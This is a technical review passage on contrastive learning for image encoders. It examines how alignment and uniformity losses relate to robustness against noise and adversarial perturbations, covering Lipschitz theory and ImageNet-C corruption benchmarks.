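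Wang and Isola tested whether alignment and uniformity cause good performance or only correlate with it across encoders. They took an STL-10 encoder trained at a poor temperature of 2.5 and continued its training with the alignment loss, the uniformity loss, or both. Training on either loss alone improved the corresponding property but worsened the other property and accuracy. Accuracy rose steadily only when they trained on both. They also varied the weights of the two losses from the start of training. Too much weight on alignment made the encoder collapse, but accuracy changed little as long as neither weight was more than about four times the other.

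These experiments are good evidence that both properties help with classification, at least for photographs. They do not test robustness, because Wang and Isola only measured accuracy or depth error on ordinary validation data, not how far noise moved an embedding.

Later authors have sometimes drawn conclusions about noise from the two losses anyway. *MoLAN* (2025), a paper on judging sentiment from several kinds of data at once, adds a contrastive training step intended to separate useful information from noise. Both losses fell, and the paper takes the lower uniformity loss as a sign that noise had become easier to distinguish. But a lower uniformity loss shows only that the embeddings of different inputs lie further apart. If noise also moves each embedding further, which it might, the encoder would be no more robust than before.

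### What the alignment loss leaves out

The alignment loss depends on which pairs the researcher chooses. If the augmentations barely change a photograph, almost any encoder gives the two copies similar embeddings, so a low loss is little evidence of the encoder's quality. In *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning*, Zhang, Wang and Wang trained encoders on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with crops of different sizes. When each crop covered at least 99% of the photograph, the encoder soon learned to place crops of the same photograph closer together than crops of different photographs, but a linear classifier reached only 25% accuracy. With crops covering anywhere from 8% to 100% of the photograph, accuracy was 75%.

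Some papers measure alignment on a different kind of pair. *Predict and Reconstruct* (2026), a study of text encoders, uses pairs from the same class, so its alignment score measures how compact the classes are. *Learning Transferable Sensor Models via Language-Informed Pretraining* (2026) pairs sensor recordings with written descriptions, so its score measures how well the two kinds of data match. It tracks the uniformity of each kind separately, because the text side could otherwise hide a collapse on the sensor side. The sign of the alignment score also varies between papers. In *On the Similarities of Embeddings in Contrastive Learning*, a higher value means greater invariance.

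Without normalisation, the alignment loss also depends on the overall size of the vectors. *Evaluating the Representation Space of Diffusion Models via Self-Supervised Principles* (2026) tracked an image generator during training on CIFAR-10. The quality of its images improved, and so did a relative measure of invariance, which compares what different versions of an image share with what differs between them. But the alignment loss rose throughout, which would normally suggest worsening invariance. The paper prefers the relative measure because it stays stable when all features grow together.

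Neither loss depends on which inputs become neighbours, as Wang and Liu showed with their swapping argument. Zhang, Wang and Wang show that a perfectly aligned encoder that places different photographs at random minimises both losses, yet its accuracy is close to chance, or 10% for ten equally common classes. *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (2022) proves a similar result for encoders with the lowest possible contrastive loss, provided that no two inputs can produce the same augmentation.

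Zhang, Wang and Wang propose a measure that needs no labels. For each augmentation of a photograph, they find the farthest augmentation of the same photograph and the nearest augmentation of any other. The average confusion ratio is the share of cases in which the augmentation from the other photograph is at least as close as the one from the same photograph. To get the measure, they divide 1 minus this ratio after training by 1 minus the ratio before training. It followed classification accuracy closely as they varied the type and strength of augmentation on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Like the alignment loss, however, it covers only the augmentations the researcher selected, not noise in general.

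### Collapse that the uniformity loss barely registers

The best-known criticism of the uniformity loss comes from Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking The Uniformity Metric in Self-Supervised Learning*. They list four properties that a good measure of uniformity should have:

- Reordering the inputs should not change it.
- Duplicating the whole dataset should not change it.
- Repeating every entry of each embedding should make it worse, because the copies are redundant.
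- Adding entries that are always zero should make it worse, because they leave dimensions unused.

Fang and colleagues prove that the uniformity loss has only the first property. Their objection about duplicated data applies to the version without self-pairs. Duplicating the four points on the circle raises that version of the loss from −4.40 to −1.87, because each embedding then has a copy at distance 0. The version with self-pairs stays at −1.35.

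The other two failures are more serious because they concern partial, or dimensional, collapse. The uniformity loss depends only on distances between embeddings, and unused dimensions do not alter those distances. Fang and colleagues generated evenly spread artificial embeddings and set a growing share of their entries to zero. The loss hardly changed even when 80% of the entries were zero. This is because the lowest possible loss, calculated from its formula, is −3.97 for an even spread over 256 dimensions and only slightly higher, −3.84, for one over 51. The loss rises sharply when embeddings collapse into two or three dimensions, but it can hardly change when most of a large latent space goes unused.

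Fang and colleagues propose to measure how far the embeddings are from an even spread with the Wasserstein distance, which is the least effort needed to rearrange one distribution into another. To make this easy to compute, they treat the embeddings as a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and approximate the even spread by another Gaussian. The distance is then

*W* = √( ‖μ‖² + 1 + tr Σ − (2/√*m*) tr Σ^(1/2) ),

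where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. *W* is 0 for an even spread and 1.41 when all embeddings coincide. An even spread over a fifth of the dimensions gives 1.05, so *W* clearly registers the collapse that the uniformity loss almost misses.

The following CIFAR-10 results compare the measures on trained encoders. Lower is better for all three losses. The fourth row is for MoCo v2, an improved version of MoCo, with *W* added to its training loss.

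| Method | Accuracy | Alignment loss | Uniformity loss | *W* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL | 89.53% | 0.31 | −2.99 | 1.21 |
| SimCLR | 89.85% | 0.47 | −3.75 | 1.04 |
| MoCo v2 | 90.65% | 0.51 | −3.75 | 1.06 |
| MoCo v2 with *W* | 91.41% | 0.63 | −3.84 | 0.33 |
| Barlow Twins | 91.16% | 0.75 | −3.91 | 0.22 |

Adding *W* to MoCo v2 reduced *W* by more than two thirds but lowered the uniformity loss by only 0.09. Accuracy increased although alignment got worse. The alignment losses are far from zero, so trained encoders are only partly insensitive even to the changes used in training. For example, SimCLR's alignment loss of 0.47 corresponds to a typical distance of 0.69 between two augmentations of one photograph, about half the distance between embeddings at a right angle.

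*W* also misses some unevenness because it depends only on the mean and covariance. The four points at right angles have the same mean and covariance as points spread evenly around a circle, so *W* gives them a perfect uniformity score. In *T-REGS*, Mordacq, Loiseaux and colleagues (2025) raise a similar objection to training methods such as Barlow Twins, which control only correlations and can miss clumps of embeddings. They also point out that the matrix square root in *W* can cause numerical problems.

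Mordacq and colleagues instead use the length of the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of straight links that connects all embeddings. A longer tree means a more even spread, provided the embeddings stay on the hypersphere. They prove that, for up to *m* + 1 embeddings, the tree is longest when all pairs are equally far apart. For very large samples, it is longest when the distribution is uniform. In a test with 10,000 artificial embeddings in 1,024 dimensions, tree length responded to dimensional collapse about as clearly as *W* did.

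### Measuring the effect of noise directly

These replacements describe the latent space better, but they still use only clean inputs or augmentations. The alignment formula suggests a direct test of robustness: use a clean input and its noisy copy as the pair. The average distance is then the displacement. Dividing it by the typical distance between unrelated inputs gives a relative displacement at each noise level σ:

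relative displacement(σ) = E‖*f*(*x* + *n*) − *f*(*x*)‖ / E‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)‖,

where *n* is noise of strength σ and *x*′ is an unrelated input.

Dividing the displacement by the distance between unrelated inputs prevents an encoder from appearing robust just because all its embeddings lie close together. Suppose noise moves the embeddings of one encoder by 0.2 and those of another by 0.1, and that unrelated inputs lie 1.4 apart in the first encoder and 0.3 apart in the second. The relative displacements are 0.14 and 0.33, so the second encoder is less robust despite its smaller displacement. A fully collapsed encoder gets no score because the ratio is 0/0. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) uses the same unit to perturb embeddings, moving each one by a chosen multiple of the average distance between pairs.

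The test should cover a range of noise levels, from barely visible to strong enough to hide the subject, because two encoders can respond equally to faint noise and very differently to strong noise. Each image should be tested with many random draws. *Multi-Way Representation Alignment* reports results for a range of noise added to the embeddings rather than the inputs, with strengths from 0 to 1 times each entry's standard deviation. For one method, a strength of 0.1 produced a drift of 0.005 and lowered the rate of correct first matches from 0.373 to 0.372.

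Petrov and Kwiatkowska (2022) developed a family of similar tests for encoders in *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels*. They rank the displacement among the distances between unrelated inputs instead of dividing it by an average distance. A rank of 10% means that 10% of unrelated pairs are at most as far apart as the clean input and its perturbed copy. Ranking makes encoders with different scales comparable, but it can hide differences between small displacements. On an evenly covered hypersphere in 128 dimensions, nearly all unrelated pairs lie between 1.2 and 1.6 apart, so displacements of 0.1 and 1.0 would both rank at almost 0%. Reporting the ratio as well is useful because it would distinguish them.

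### Neighbours kept

A researcher can also test whether a search would still return the same images after noise is added to a photograph, which displacement does not show. The researcher stores the embeddings of many other clean images, finds the *k* nearest to the clean photograph and the *k* nearest to its noisy copy, and counts how many images appear in both lists. If seven of ten images appear in both, the share kept is 70%. The result depends on *k* and on the size of the collection, since a larger collection usually has more images at nearly the same distance.

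Petrov and Kwiatkowska instead measure nearest-neighbour accuracy, the share of inputs whose clean original is still the nearest stored image to the perturbed copy. They also measure breakaway risk, the probability that the perturbed copy lies closer to one randomly chosen other input than to its original. A low breakaway risk does not guarantee a high nearest-neighbour accuracy. Under their attack, SimCLR had a breakaway risk of only 0.039%, but its nearest-neighbour accuracy was just 0.10%. In a collection of 10,000 images, a risk of 0.039% means that about four images on average lie closer to the perturbed copy than its original does, and one is enough to stop the original from being the nearest.

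Neighbour scores can also be unstable if the stored embeddings change. In *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, moving 2% of the embeddings far enough brought several common similarity scores close to zero, including one based on shared nearest neighbours. Keeping the stored images clean and perturbing one query at a time avoids this problem, because a badly displaced query then affects only its own score.

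### Random and worst-case perturbations

Random noise and deliberate attacks need separate results. For random noise, the measure is the embedding's average displacement over many draws, ideally with the spread across images. For an attack, it is the largest displacement that an input change within a size limit can cause, which nobody can compute exactly for a typical deep network. Petrov and Kwiatkowska approximate it with projected gradient descent. The method starts from a small random change and repeatedly alters every pixel value slightly in the direction that increases the displacement, trimming the total change whenever it exceeds the limit. A targeted version moves the embedding towards that of another chosen image, so that a cat might be mistaken for a dog.

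Such a search finds a damaging perturbation, but not necessarily the worst one, so a weak search can make an encoder look more robust than it is. For one self-supervised encoder, PixPro, the typical displacement ranked at 14% after five steps and at 99.9% after 50, with the same limit on pixel changes. Researchers who report worst-case displacement should therefore give the number of steps and the size limit, and check that more steps no longer change the result.

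Petrov and Kwiatkowska also use centre smoothing, which does not depend on the success of an attack. It adds Gaussian noise to an input many times and calculates, with a stated level of confidence, the radius of a ball in the latent space that contains at least half of the resulting embeddings. A smaller radius means that the encoder keeps noisy copies closer together. Petrov and Kwiatkowska express the radius as a rank among the distances between clean inputs so that it can be compared across encoders. Up to half of the noisy copies may lie outside the ball, so some may be displaced far even when the radius is small.

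## Why would small noise leave an embedding near its clean version?

The usual argument starts with training, which lowers the alignment loss and so brings the embeddings of most positive pairs close together. A photograph and its slightly noisy copy are much like a positive pair, so their embeddings should be close too. Uniformity keeps the embeddings of different photographs far apart, so the noisy copy should still lie nearer to its original than to any other photograph.

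Each step holds under conditions that can be stated exactly. The step from augmentations to noise needs the strongest condition, that the encoder's output never changes quickly with its input. A separate line of theory, about the hidden factors behind an image, reaches a similar conclusion without that condition but requires other demanding assumptions.

### What a low alignment loss guarantees

The alignment loss is a mean squared distance, so Markov's inequality limits how often that distance can be large. For a quantity that is never negative, the share of cases in which it reaches *a* or more is at most its mean divided by *a*.

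Suppose the alignment loss is 0.04, which corresponds to a typical distance of 0.2. A pair more than 0.5 apart has a squared distance above 0.25, so at most 0.04/0.25 = 16% of pairs can be that far apart. If more were, they would push the mean squared distance above 0.04 even if every other pair had a distance of 0.

This bound needs no assumption about the network, but it is loose at the alignment losses that trained encoders reach. Fang and colleagues measured an alignment loss of 0.47 for a SimCLR encoder on CIFAR-10. At that loss, the bound allows every pair to be more than 0.5 apart and up to 47% of pairs to be more than 1 apart. The true shares may be much smaller, since Markov's inequality has to hold for even the worst distribution of distances.

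The bound is also limited to pairs of augmentations, while the robustness claim is about the clean photograph. Wang and Isola call an encoder perfectly aligned if positive pairs have equal embeddings with probability 1. SimCLR crops and recolours images at random, so the exact original almost never appears in training. An encoder could therefore place the originals anywhere and still meet the definition. A real network is unlikely to do this, but ruling it out requires an assumption about the network as well as the loss.

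### From augmentations to noise

If training uses noisy copies as positives, the bound applies to them too, but it is weaker when such pairs are rare. Suppose half of all positive pairs consist of a photograph and its noisy copy, and the alignment loss, the mean squared distance over all positive pairs, is 0.04. Even if the noisy pairs accounted for all of the loss, their mean squared distance would be at most 0.08, so at most 32% of them could be more than 0.5 apart. If only one pair in ten were noisy, their mean squared distance could be as high as 0.4, and the bound would allow all of them to be more than 0.5 apart.

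The same reasoning extends to noise that only resembles an augmentation. If every kind of noisy pair is at most *K* times as common in the test as in training, the mean squared displacement is at most *K* times the alignment loss. For mild blur, which SimCLR sometimes applies, *K* might be moderate. Crops and colour changes practically never produce independent noise in each pixel, so there is no useful *K* for that kind of noise.

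To cover such noise, the argument needs a limit on how fast the encoder's output can change. The Lipschitz constant *L* is the smallest number for which

‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)‖ ≤ *L* ‖*x* − *x*′‖

holds for all inputs *x* and *x*′. Noise *n* then moves the embedding by at most *L*‖*n*‖, whatever its direction. A small enough *L* would therefore protect against deliberate attacks as well as random noise.

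### How much displacement is harmless

Suppose a collection contains the clean photograph, and the nearest other embedding is a distance *r* from the photograph's embedding. If noise moves the photograph's embedding by *d*, the noisy copy's embedding is *d* from the original's and at least *r* − *d* from every other embedding. The original therefore remains the nearest stored image whenever *d* is less than *r*/2.

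Uniformity makes *r* large. Suppose 50,000 embeddings are drawn independently and uniformly from the unit hypersphere in 128 dimensions. The cosine similarity of two of them has a standard deviation of about 0.09, and the highest similarity between one embedding and any other is typically about 0.36. This corresponds to a distance of about 1.1, so any displacement below about 0.55 is harmless. The number of embeddings makes little difference in so many dimensions, and *r* would still be about 1.0 with a billion of them.

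Real latent spaces are more crowded. If 50,000 embeddings spread evenly over only 10 dimensions, the same calculation gives an *r* of about 0.4. Photographs of one class also cluster. Wang and Liu measured a within-class similarity of 0.38 at a temperature of 0.3, which corresponds to a distance of about 1.1, and the nearest photograph in the class is usually closer than the average one.

A prediction can be wrong even if the noisy embedding keeps the same neighbour. *Chaos Is a Ladder* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that, even with perfect alignment and the greatest possible uniformity, the other photographs around a noisy dog and its original can belong to random classes. For classifiers, the margin takes the place of *r*/2. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) states that if a prediction withstands every movement of the embedding up to ε, it withstands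 every change of the input up to ε/*L*. With ε = 0.55 and *L* = 2, the input can change by a length of 0.275, or about 0.005 per value in an image with 3,072 pixel values. An attack that changes every value by 8/255 has a length of 1.74. To withstand it with the same margin, the encoder would need an *L* below about 0.32.

### Does contrastive training lower the Lipschitz constant?

Pang and colleagues argue that it does, without any explicit penalty. They start from the set of all pairs of inputs that are at most a distance *c* apart. Minimising the average distance between the embeddings of such pairs gives similar inputs similar embeddings. They treat SimCLR's positive pairs as samples from this set and conclude that contrastive training is "heuristically minimizing the Lipschitz constant". An adversarial example lies close to its original by design, so its embedding should then lie close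 too. (Their own method, RUSH, also adds random noise to the training pairs, so its results do not isolate the effect of crops and colour changes.)

But two crops of one photograph can differ enormously in their pixel values. Pang and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the distance between inputs should be read as a distance in meaning. People would judge an attacked photograph to mean the same as the original, so an encoder with a small Lipschitz constant for semantic distance would be safe. However, training only encourages this behaviour for crops and colour changes, and the dispute is over whether it extends to perturbations that an attacker computes.

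Low alignment loss on pairs of very different images also does not rule out a large Lipschitz constant. The constant is the largest ratio of embedding distance to input distance, so it can be large even when the embeddings are close, provided the inputs are closer still. Suppose two crops differ by 20 in pixel distance and their embeddings by 0.2, a ratio of 0.01. The same encoder might move an embedding by 1.0 when the pixels change by only 0.5, a ratio of 2.

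Even a direct penalty on the Lipschitz constant does not guarantee that it stays below the desired value. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* penalises the network whenever the ratio for a training example and a sampled neighbour exceeds that value. According to the paper, the actual constant will be higher in practice because the penalty applies only to the sampled pairs. Contrastive training also uses sampled pairs, and its loss does not include the ratio.

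A more formal version of the claim comes from robotics. In *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train an encoder on short recordings of a simulated robot's movements. Two recordings form a positive pair if the robot had the same physical properties, such as mass and friction, in both. They prove that the square root of the alignment loss bounds a Lipschitz constant. If the loss is low, the recordings for one set of properties form a tight cluster in the latent space. If two sets of properties can produce enough of the same movements, some recording lies near the centres of both clusters, so the centres must be near each other.

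This constant compares the distance between two cluster centres with the total variation distance between two distributions of recordings, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. It does not limit how far a single recording's embedding can move, which is what matters for noise. In the last step of the proof, Xu and colleagues also divide by the total variation distance and treat it as fixed. The resulting bound grows without limit as the two distributions become more alike, so it is weakest for small changes.

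The formula can also give a bound too loose to be useful. For an alignment loss of 0.04, an overlap of one half and 128 dimensions, it gives an upper limit of 6.7 on the distance between the centres, although points on a unit hypersphere are never more than 2 apart.

Another theorem in the same paper applies better to photographs. It separates the features that a positive pair shares from the nuisance features that differ between the two. For small differences, the distance between the pair's embeddings is roughly the encoder's sensitivity to the nuisance features times the difference in those features. Lowering the alignment loss therefore lowers that sensitivity. For SimCLR, the nuisance features are things like framing and tint.

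Xu and colleagues then infer that the encoder's total sensitivity falls, since the square of the total is the sum of the squares of the two parts. That follows only if the sensitivity to shared features does not rise. The contrastive loss can raise that sensitivity because it rewards the encoder for telling different inputs apart.

### Theorems that assume a Lipschitz encoder

Much of the theory on contrastive learning assumes a Lipschitz encoder. *Towards the Generalization of Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (Huang, Yi and colleagues, 2021) uses this assumption to explain why contrastive training produces embeddings that are easy to classify. It defines the augmented distance between two photographs as the smallest pixel distance between an augmentation of one and an augmentation of the other. Two photographs of dogs against different backgrounds may look very different but have a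 small augmented distance, because they can yield nearly identical crops of the head.

Their theorems use two further quantities. A share σ of each class has to lie within an augmented distance δ of one another, and *R*_ε is the share of photographs for which some two augmentations have embeddings more than ε apart. Theorem 1 concerns a classifier that assigns each photograph to the nearest class centre. If the centres are far enough apart, its error rate is at most

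(1 − σ) + *R*_ε.

Theorem 2 connects *R*_ε to the alignment loss:

*R*_ε ≤ η(ε) × √(alignment loss),

where η(ε) depends on *L* and on the augmentations. By Theorem 3, lowering the repulsion part of InfoNCE drives the class centres apart, provided the augmentations bring photographs of the same class close enough together.

Theorem 2 is the most relevant to robustness, because *R*_ε depends on the worst pair of augmentations for each photograph, while the alignment loss is an average. Huang and colleagues remark that the usual inequalities for averages cannot relate the two, but the Lipschitz assumption can. If one setting of crop and colour gives a distant embedding, slightly different settings must give embeddings that are nearly as distant. A bad pair of augmentations therefore comes with many others that are almost as bad, and together they raise the average.

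The resulting bound is extremely loose. In the simplest case, with a single continuous augmentation parameter, at most six discrete transformations, *L* = 1 and an image that changes at a rate of at most 1 with the parameter, the formula gives η(0.5) = 864. With an alignment loss of 0.04, the upper bound on *R*_0.5 is then 173, although *R*_0.5 is a share and cannot exceed 1. The bound guarantees that at most 10% of photographs have a badly placed augmentation only if the loss is below about 1.3 × 10⁻⁸. The theorem shows that *R*_ε goes to zero as alignment becomes perfect, but it gives no useful guarantee for any encoder that people actually train.

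Huang and colleagues tested the role of the augmentations but not the Lipschitz assumption. SimCLR's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 89.8% with five types of augmentation and 62.7% with cropping alone. This fits their account of how overlapping augmentations bring the embeddings of a class together, but it does not show how large *L* is.

Later work also assumes a Lipschitz encoder. *ArCL* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2023) does so throughout, and *An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) does so to express an error bound in terms of pixel distances. This is a mild assumption for results about classification, since most networks have some finite *L*. For results about robustness, it comes close to assuming the conclusion, because an encoder with a small *L* is robust to small noise by definition, while one with a finite but huge *L* may not be robust at all. None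 of these theorems derives a small *L* from alignment and uniformity.

### Recovering the factors behind an image

Another line of theory reaches robustness without a Lipschitz constant. It supposes that a limited number of hidden factors, such as an object's position, its colour and the lighting, determine each image. *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (2021) proves that contrastive training can recover these latent factors. Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026), in *The Loss Is Not Enough*, give a new proof for the following setting:

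- The factors of an image form a vector *z* of length 1, and these vectors are evenly distributed over a unit hypersphere.
- A generator *g* turns each *z* into an image and never produces the same image from two different vectors.
- The factors *z*′ of the positive partner have a probability density proportional to exp(κ *z*·*z*′). Every *z*′ is possible, but those near *z* are more likely.
- The encoder can compute any function, the number of negatives is unlimited and training reaches the lowest possible loss.

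In this limit, the InfoNCE loss measures how well the encoder predicts the distribution of partners. The encoder's prediction is proportional to exp(*f*(*g*(*z*))·*f*(*g*(*z*′))/τ), and the loss is lowest when this matches the true distribution. If κ = 1/τ, a match requires

*f*(*g*(*z*)) · *f*(*g*(*z*′)) = *z* · *z*′

for almost all pairs. For vectors of length 1, equal dot products mean equal distances. The embedding of an image is therefore its vector of true factors, apart from a rotation or reflection of the whole latent space.

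A small change in the factors therefore moves the embedding by the same distance. If the object shifts or the light dims so that the factors move by 0.05, the embedding also moves by 0.05.

Pixel noise is different because it usually produces an image that the generator could not have made. If *z* has 128 entries and a fixed length, the images the generator can make near a given one vary in only 127 directions. A small photograph has 3,072 pixel values. Independent noise spreads its squared length evenly over all 3,072 directions, so only about 4% of it lies along the 127 that correspond to changes in the factors. The other 96% moves the image outside the set on which the theorem constrains the encoder.

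The assumption about partners also fails in practice. Crops and colour changes do not turn one breed of dog into another, so some factors are always the same within a positive pair. This violates what Zaliaduonis and colleagues call the diversity condition, which requires that, for almost every image, the possible partners cover every part of the factor space that the data occupy.

They prove that an encoder that preserves distances no longer has the lowest loss when some factors never vary within a pair. Their counterexample slightly shrinks the factors that do vary, then scales the vector back to length 1. This brings positive pairs closer together while barely reducing uniformity. It also makes the embedding less sensitive to changes like those in the augmentations and more sensitive to changes in the factors that augmentations don't alter. Making an embedding more robust to one kind of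 noise may thus make it less robust to another.

They tested the theory on artificial data with factors on an ordinary sphere, using five different generators. They measured recovery with *R*², the share of the variation in the true factors that a linear function of the embedding can predict. When every factor varied within pairs, a plain network reached an *R*² of at least 0.99 for all five generators. When one coordinate stayed fixed, *R*² fell to between 0.05 and 0.25 for four of them and to 0.72 for the fifth, with large differences between runs. This is far worse than the slight distortion in their proof. Encoders designed to invert the generator still reached at least 0.88 for the four generators that allowed this. The structure of the network can therefore make up for much of what the augmentations lack, although nobody has such an inverse for real photographs.

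*Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* reports good recovery even when the data severely violated its assumptions. The two sets of results are compatible if a distribution of partners with the wrong shape harms recovery less than a factor that never varies.

Both proofs also require the lowest possible loss, which real training never quite reaches. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen and Marconato, 2025) proves that two models can make almost identical predictions, both arbitrarily close to the best possible, and still have dissimilar representations. The result covers a family of models that includes language models and models from several other kinds of pre-training. If the same holds for contrastive encoders, a loss just above the minimum does not guarantee that distances in the latent space are approximately right.

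### Random noise and the worst direction

Even where the argument applies, it concerns average displacement, and the embedding can still be extremely sensitive to noise in a particular direction. Near a given photograph, a smooth encoder behaves approximately like a linear map called its Jacobian, which records how fast each entry of the embedding changes with each pixel value. The Jacobian amplifies some patterns of pixel change and suppresses others, by factors called its singular values. An embedding on the unit hypersphere in 128 dimensions can move in only 127 independent directions, so at most 127 singular values are above zero.

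Take a photograph with 3,072 pixel values, and suppose that one singular value is 2 and the other 126 are 0.1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per pixel value has a length of about 0.01 × √3072 ≈ 0.55. It typically moves the embedding by

0.01 × √(2² + 126 × 0.1²) ≈ 0.023.

An attacker can instead put the entire length of 0.55 into the most sensitive direction. This moves the embedding by 2 × 0.55 ≈ 1.1, about 48 times as far as noise of the same length does.

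In the ideally even latent space with 50,000 embeddings, a displacement below 0.55 could not change the nearest neighbour. Random noise would reach that limit only if its component along the sensitive direction were more than 27 standard deviations from zero. The attack moves the embedding twice as far as the limit, so a perturbation half as long would reach it. That is about 0.005 per pixel value, little more than one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The attack figures are only a rough guide, because the linear approximation becomes less accurate for movements this large.

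The alignment loss would not reveal this sensitivity. If the positive pairs consisted of clean photographs and noisy copies like these, the loss would be 0.023², or about 0.0005, which is almost perfect alignment and nearly a thousand times lower than the SimCLR value of 0.47. The sensitive direction accounts for 76% of this loss, so suppressing it would lower the loss, but by at most 0.0004. If the direction helps to distinguish photographs, repulsion may favour keeping it.

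Theory about classifiers predicts the same gap. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that a linear classifier tolerates random noise longer than the smallest harmful perturbation by a factor proportional to √*d*, where *d* is the number of input values. For 3,072 values, √*d* is about 55. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, 2016) extends the analysis to nonlinear classifiers, with bounds that depend on how sharply the decision boundary curves, and to intermediate cases where the attacker can choose the worst perturbation only from a random subset of directions.

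If an encoder is sensitive to only a few directions in an input space of thousands of pixel values, it will barely respond to faint random noise, whether it was trained with labels, positive pairs or some other method. An embedding that moves only slightly under random noise is therefore weak evidence that alignment is responsible. Comparing the encoder with others trained differently would provide stronger evidence.

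An average over augmentations can hide failures in a similar way. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, each input has two coordinates, only the first determines its class, and the augmentation multiplies the second by a random number from a bell-shaped distribution. They prove that the alignment loss can be arbitrarily low while classification error still varies considerably with the multiplier. For instance, an encoder might ignore the second coordinate over its usual range but respond strongly to enormous values, which random multipliers almost never produce, so the average hardly changes. Zhao and colleagues propose training on the two most distant augmentations of each input instead of an average pair, which addresses rare augmentations but not noise outside the chosen set.

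### New photographs and unfamiliar noise

Training lowers the alignment loss on the training photographs, but the encoder might still align new ones poorly. Researchers can check this without labels by measuring the loss on photographs they held back. Squared distances on the unit hypersphere lie between 0 and 4, so Hoeffding's inequality can be used to bound the true loss from the measured one. If the measured loss is 0.04 on 10,000 new photographs with one pair each, the true loss for photographs of that kind is below about 0.09 with 95% confidence. At most 36% of pairs can then be more than 0.5 apart, compared with 16% if the true loss were exactly 0.04.

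No such calculation is possible for photographs from a different source. Zhao and colleagues' main theorem bounds the classification error on the augmented training data, so it extends to other data only if the augmentations make the training data resemble that data. In their example, an encoder trained on grey digits with random recolouring should also do well on red digits, although the red digits' pixel values are far from those of the originals.

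If alignment is the source of robustness, SimCLR encoders should be more robust to changes in brightness, colour and blur, which resemble their training augmentations, than to independent pixel noise or blocky JPEG artefacts, which do not. If they are equally robust to both, the cause is probably something else, such as the design of the network.

### The layer that users keep

Good alignment in *z*, the output of the projection head, does not guarantee good alignment in *h*, the backbone output that SimCLR's users keep. The head reduces 2,048 numbers to 128, so at any point there are at least 1,920 independent directions in which moving *h* slightly has practically no effect on *z*. Noise could move *h* a long way in those directions without raising the loss.

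Chen and colleagues found evidence that *h* retains information about noise. They added rotation, Gaussian noise and an edge filter to SimCLR's augmentations during training. They then trained small additional networks to identify which alteration an image had undergone from either *h* or the head's output. Both vectors had 2,048 entries in this test.

| What the network had to determine | Chance | From *h* | From the head's output |
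|---|---|---|---|
| Original or noisy | 50% | 99.5% | 59.6% |
| Original or edge-filtered | 50% | 96.6% | 56.3% |
| Which of four rotations | 25% | 67.6% | 25.6% |
| Colour or greyscale | 80% | 99.3% | 97.4% |

The head removed most of the information about noise, while *h* kept nearly all of it, even though noise was one of the training augmentations. Chen and colleagues suggest that the head discards whatever differs between positive pairs, including details that later tasks may need. This would explain why a linear classifier on ImageNet was over ten percentage points more accurate with *h* than with the head's output.

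An accuracy of 99.5% means that *h* is not invariant to noise, and that a displacement measured in *z* is no substitute for one measured in *h*. It does not mean that noise moves *h* far, because a small shift is easy to detect if it always goes in the same direction. A linear classifier could largely ignore such a shift.

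## How do contrastive encoders fare under random noise and image corruptions?

Contrastive encoders trained without labels have no consistent advantage over supervised ones on photographs degraded by noise, blur or bad weather. On ImageNet-C, the standard test, SimCLR loses a larger share of its accuracy than a supervised network of the same design, but on a different set of corruptions, encoders trained without labels lose a smaller share than supervised ones. Most of these experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and used the ResNet-50 network. Newer encoders are far more robust to corruptions, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from their learning method.

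### How ImageNet-C scores a model

Hendrycks and Dietterich divide the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C into noise, blur, weather and digital effects. The three types of random noise are Gaussian noise, which appears in poor light; shot noise, which comes from the discrete nature of light; and impulse noise, which scatters wrongly coloured pixels over the picture. Researchers are not supposed to train on any of the 15, so the test shows how a model handles corruptions it has not seen.

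Some corruptions are much harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each model with AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. For one type of corruption,

corruption error = (*E*₁ + *E*₂ + *E*₃ + *E*₄ + *E*₅) / (*A*₁ + *A*₂ + *A*₃ + *A*₄ + *A*₅),

where *E*ₛ is the model's error rate at severity *s* and *A*ₛ is AlexNet's. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over all 15 types, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and a supervised ResNet-50 scored 76.7.

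A model can get a good mCE just by being accurate on clean photographs. The relative version therefore subtracts the clean error rate from every term. Suppose AlexNet's error rate is 43.5% on clean photographs and averages 80% in fog, while a newer network's rates are 24% and 52%. The newer network's corruption error is 52/80, or 65%, but its relative corruption error is 28/36.5, or 77%. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that the relative score hardly changed between AlexNet and ResNet, so the newer networks made fewer mistakes on corrupted photographs mostly because they made fewer mistakes in general.

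Other papers report the raw error rate, the drop in accuracy in percentage points, or the share of clean accuracy lost. These measures can rank the same encoders differently.

### Encoders trained without labels

Gupta and colleagues tested ready-made ResNet-50 encoders on ImageNet-C at the lowest of its five severities, the closest to a small perturbation, and measured the share of clean accuracy that each encoder lost. On average over the 15 corruptions, SimCLR lost a 33% larger share than the supervised network. If the supervised network lost 15% of its accuracy, SimCLR would lose about 20%. SwAV, which trains an encoder to put augmentations of one photograph in the same cluster, lost a 12% larger share, and BYOL lost about the same share as the supervised network.

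Clean accuracy was 76.7% for the supervised network and 69.0% for SimCLR, so the same loss in percentage points is proportionally larger for SimCLR. This explains only part of the gap. In percentage points, SimCLR's loss would still be roughly 20% larger than the supervised network's, and SwAV's roughly 10% larger. These losses do not prove that SimCLR's embeddings moved further, because they may have moved the same distance but started closer to a class boundary.

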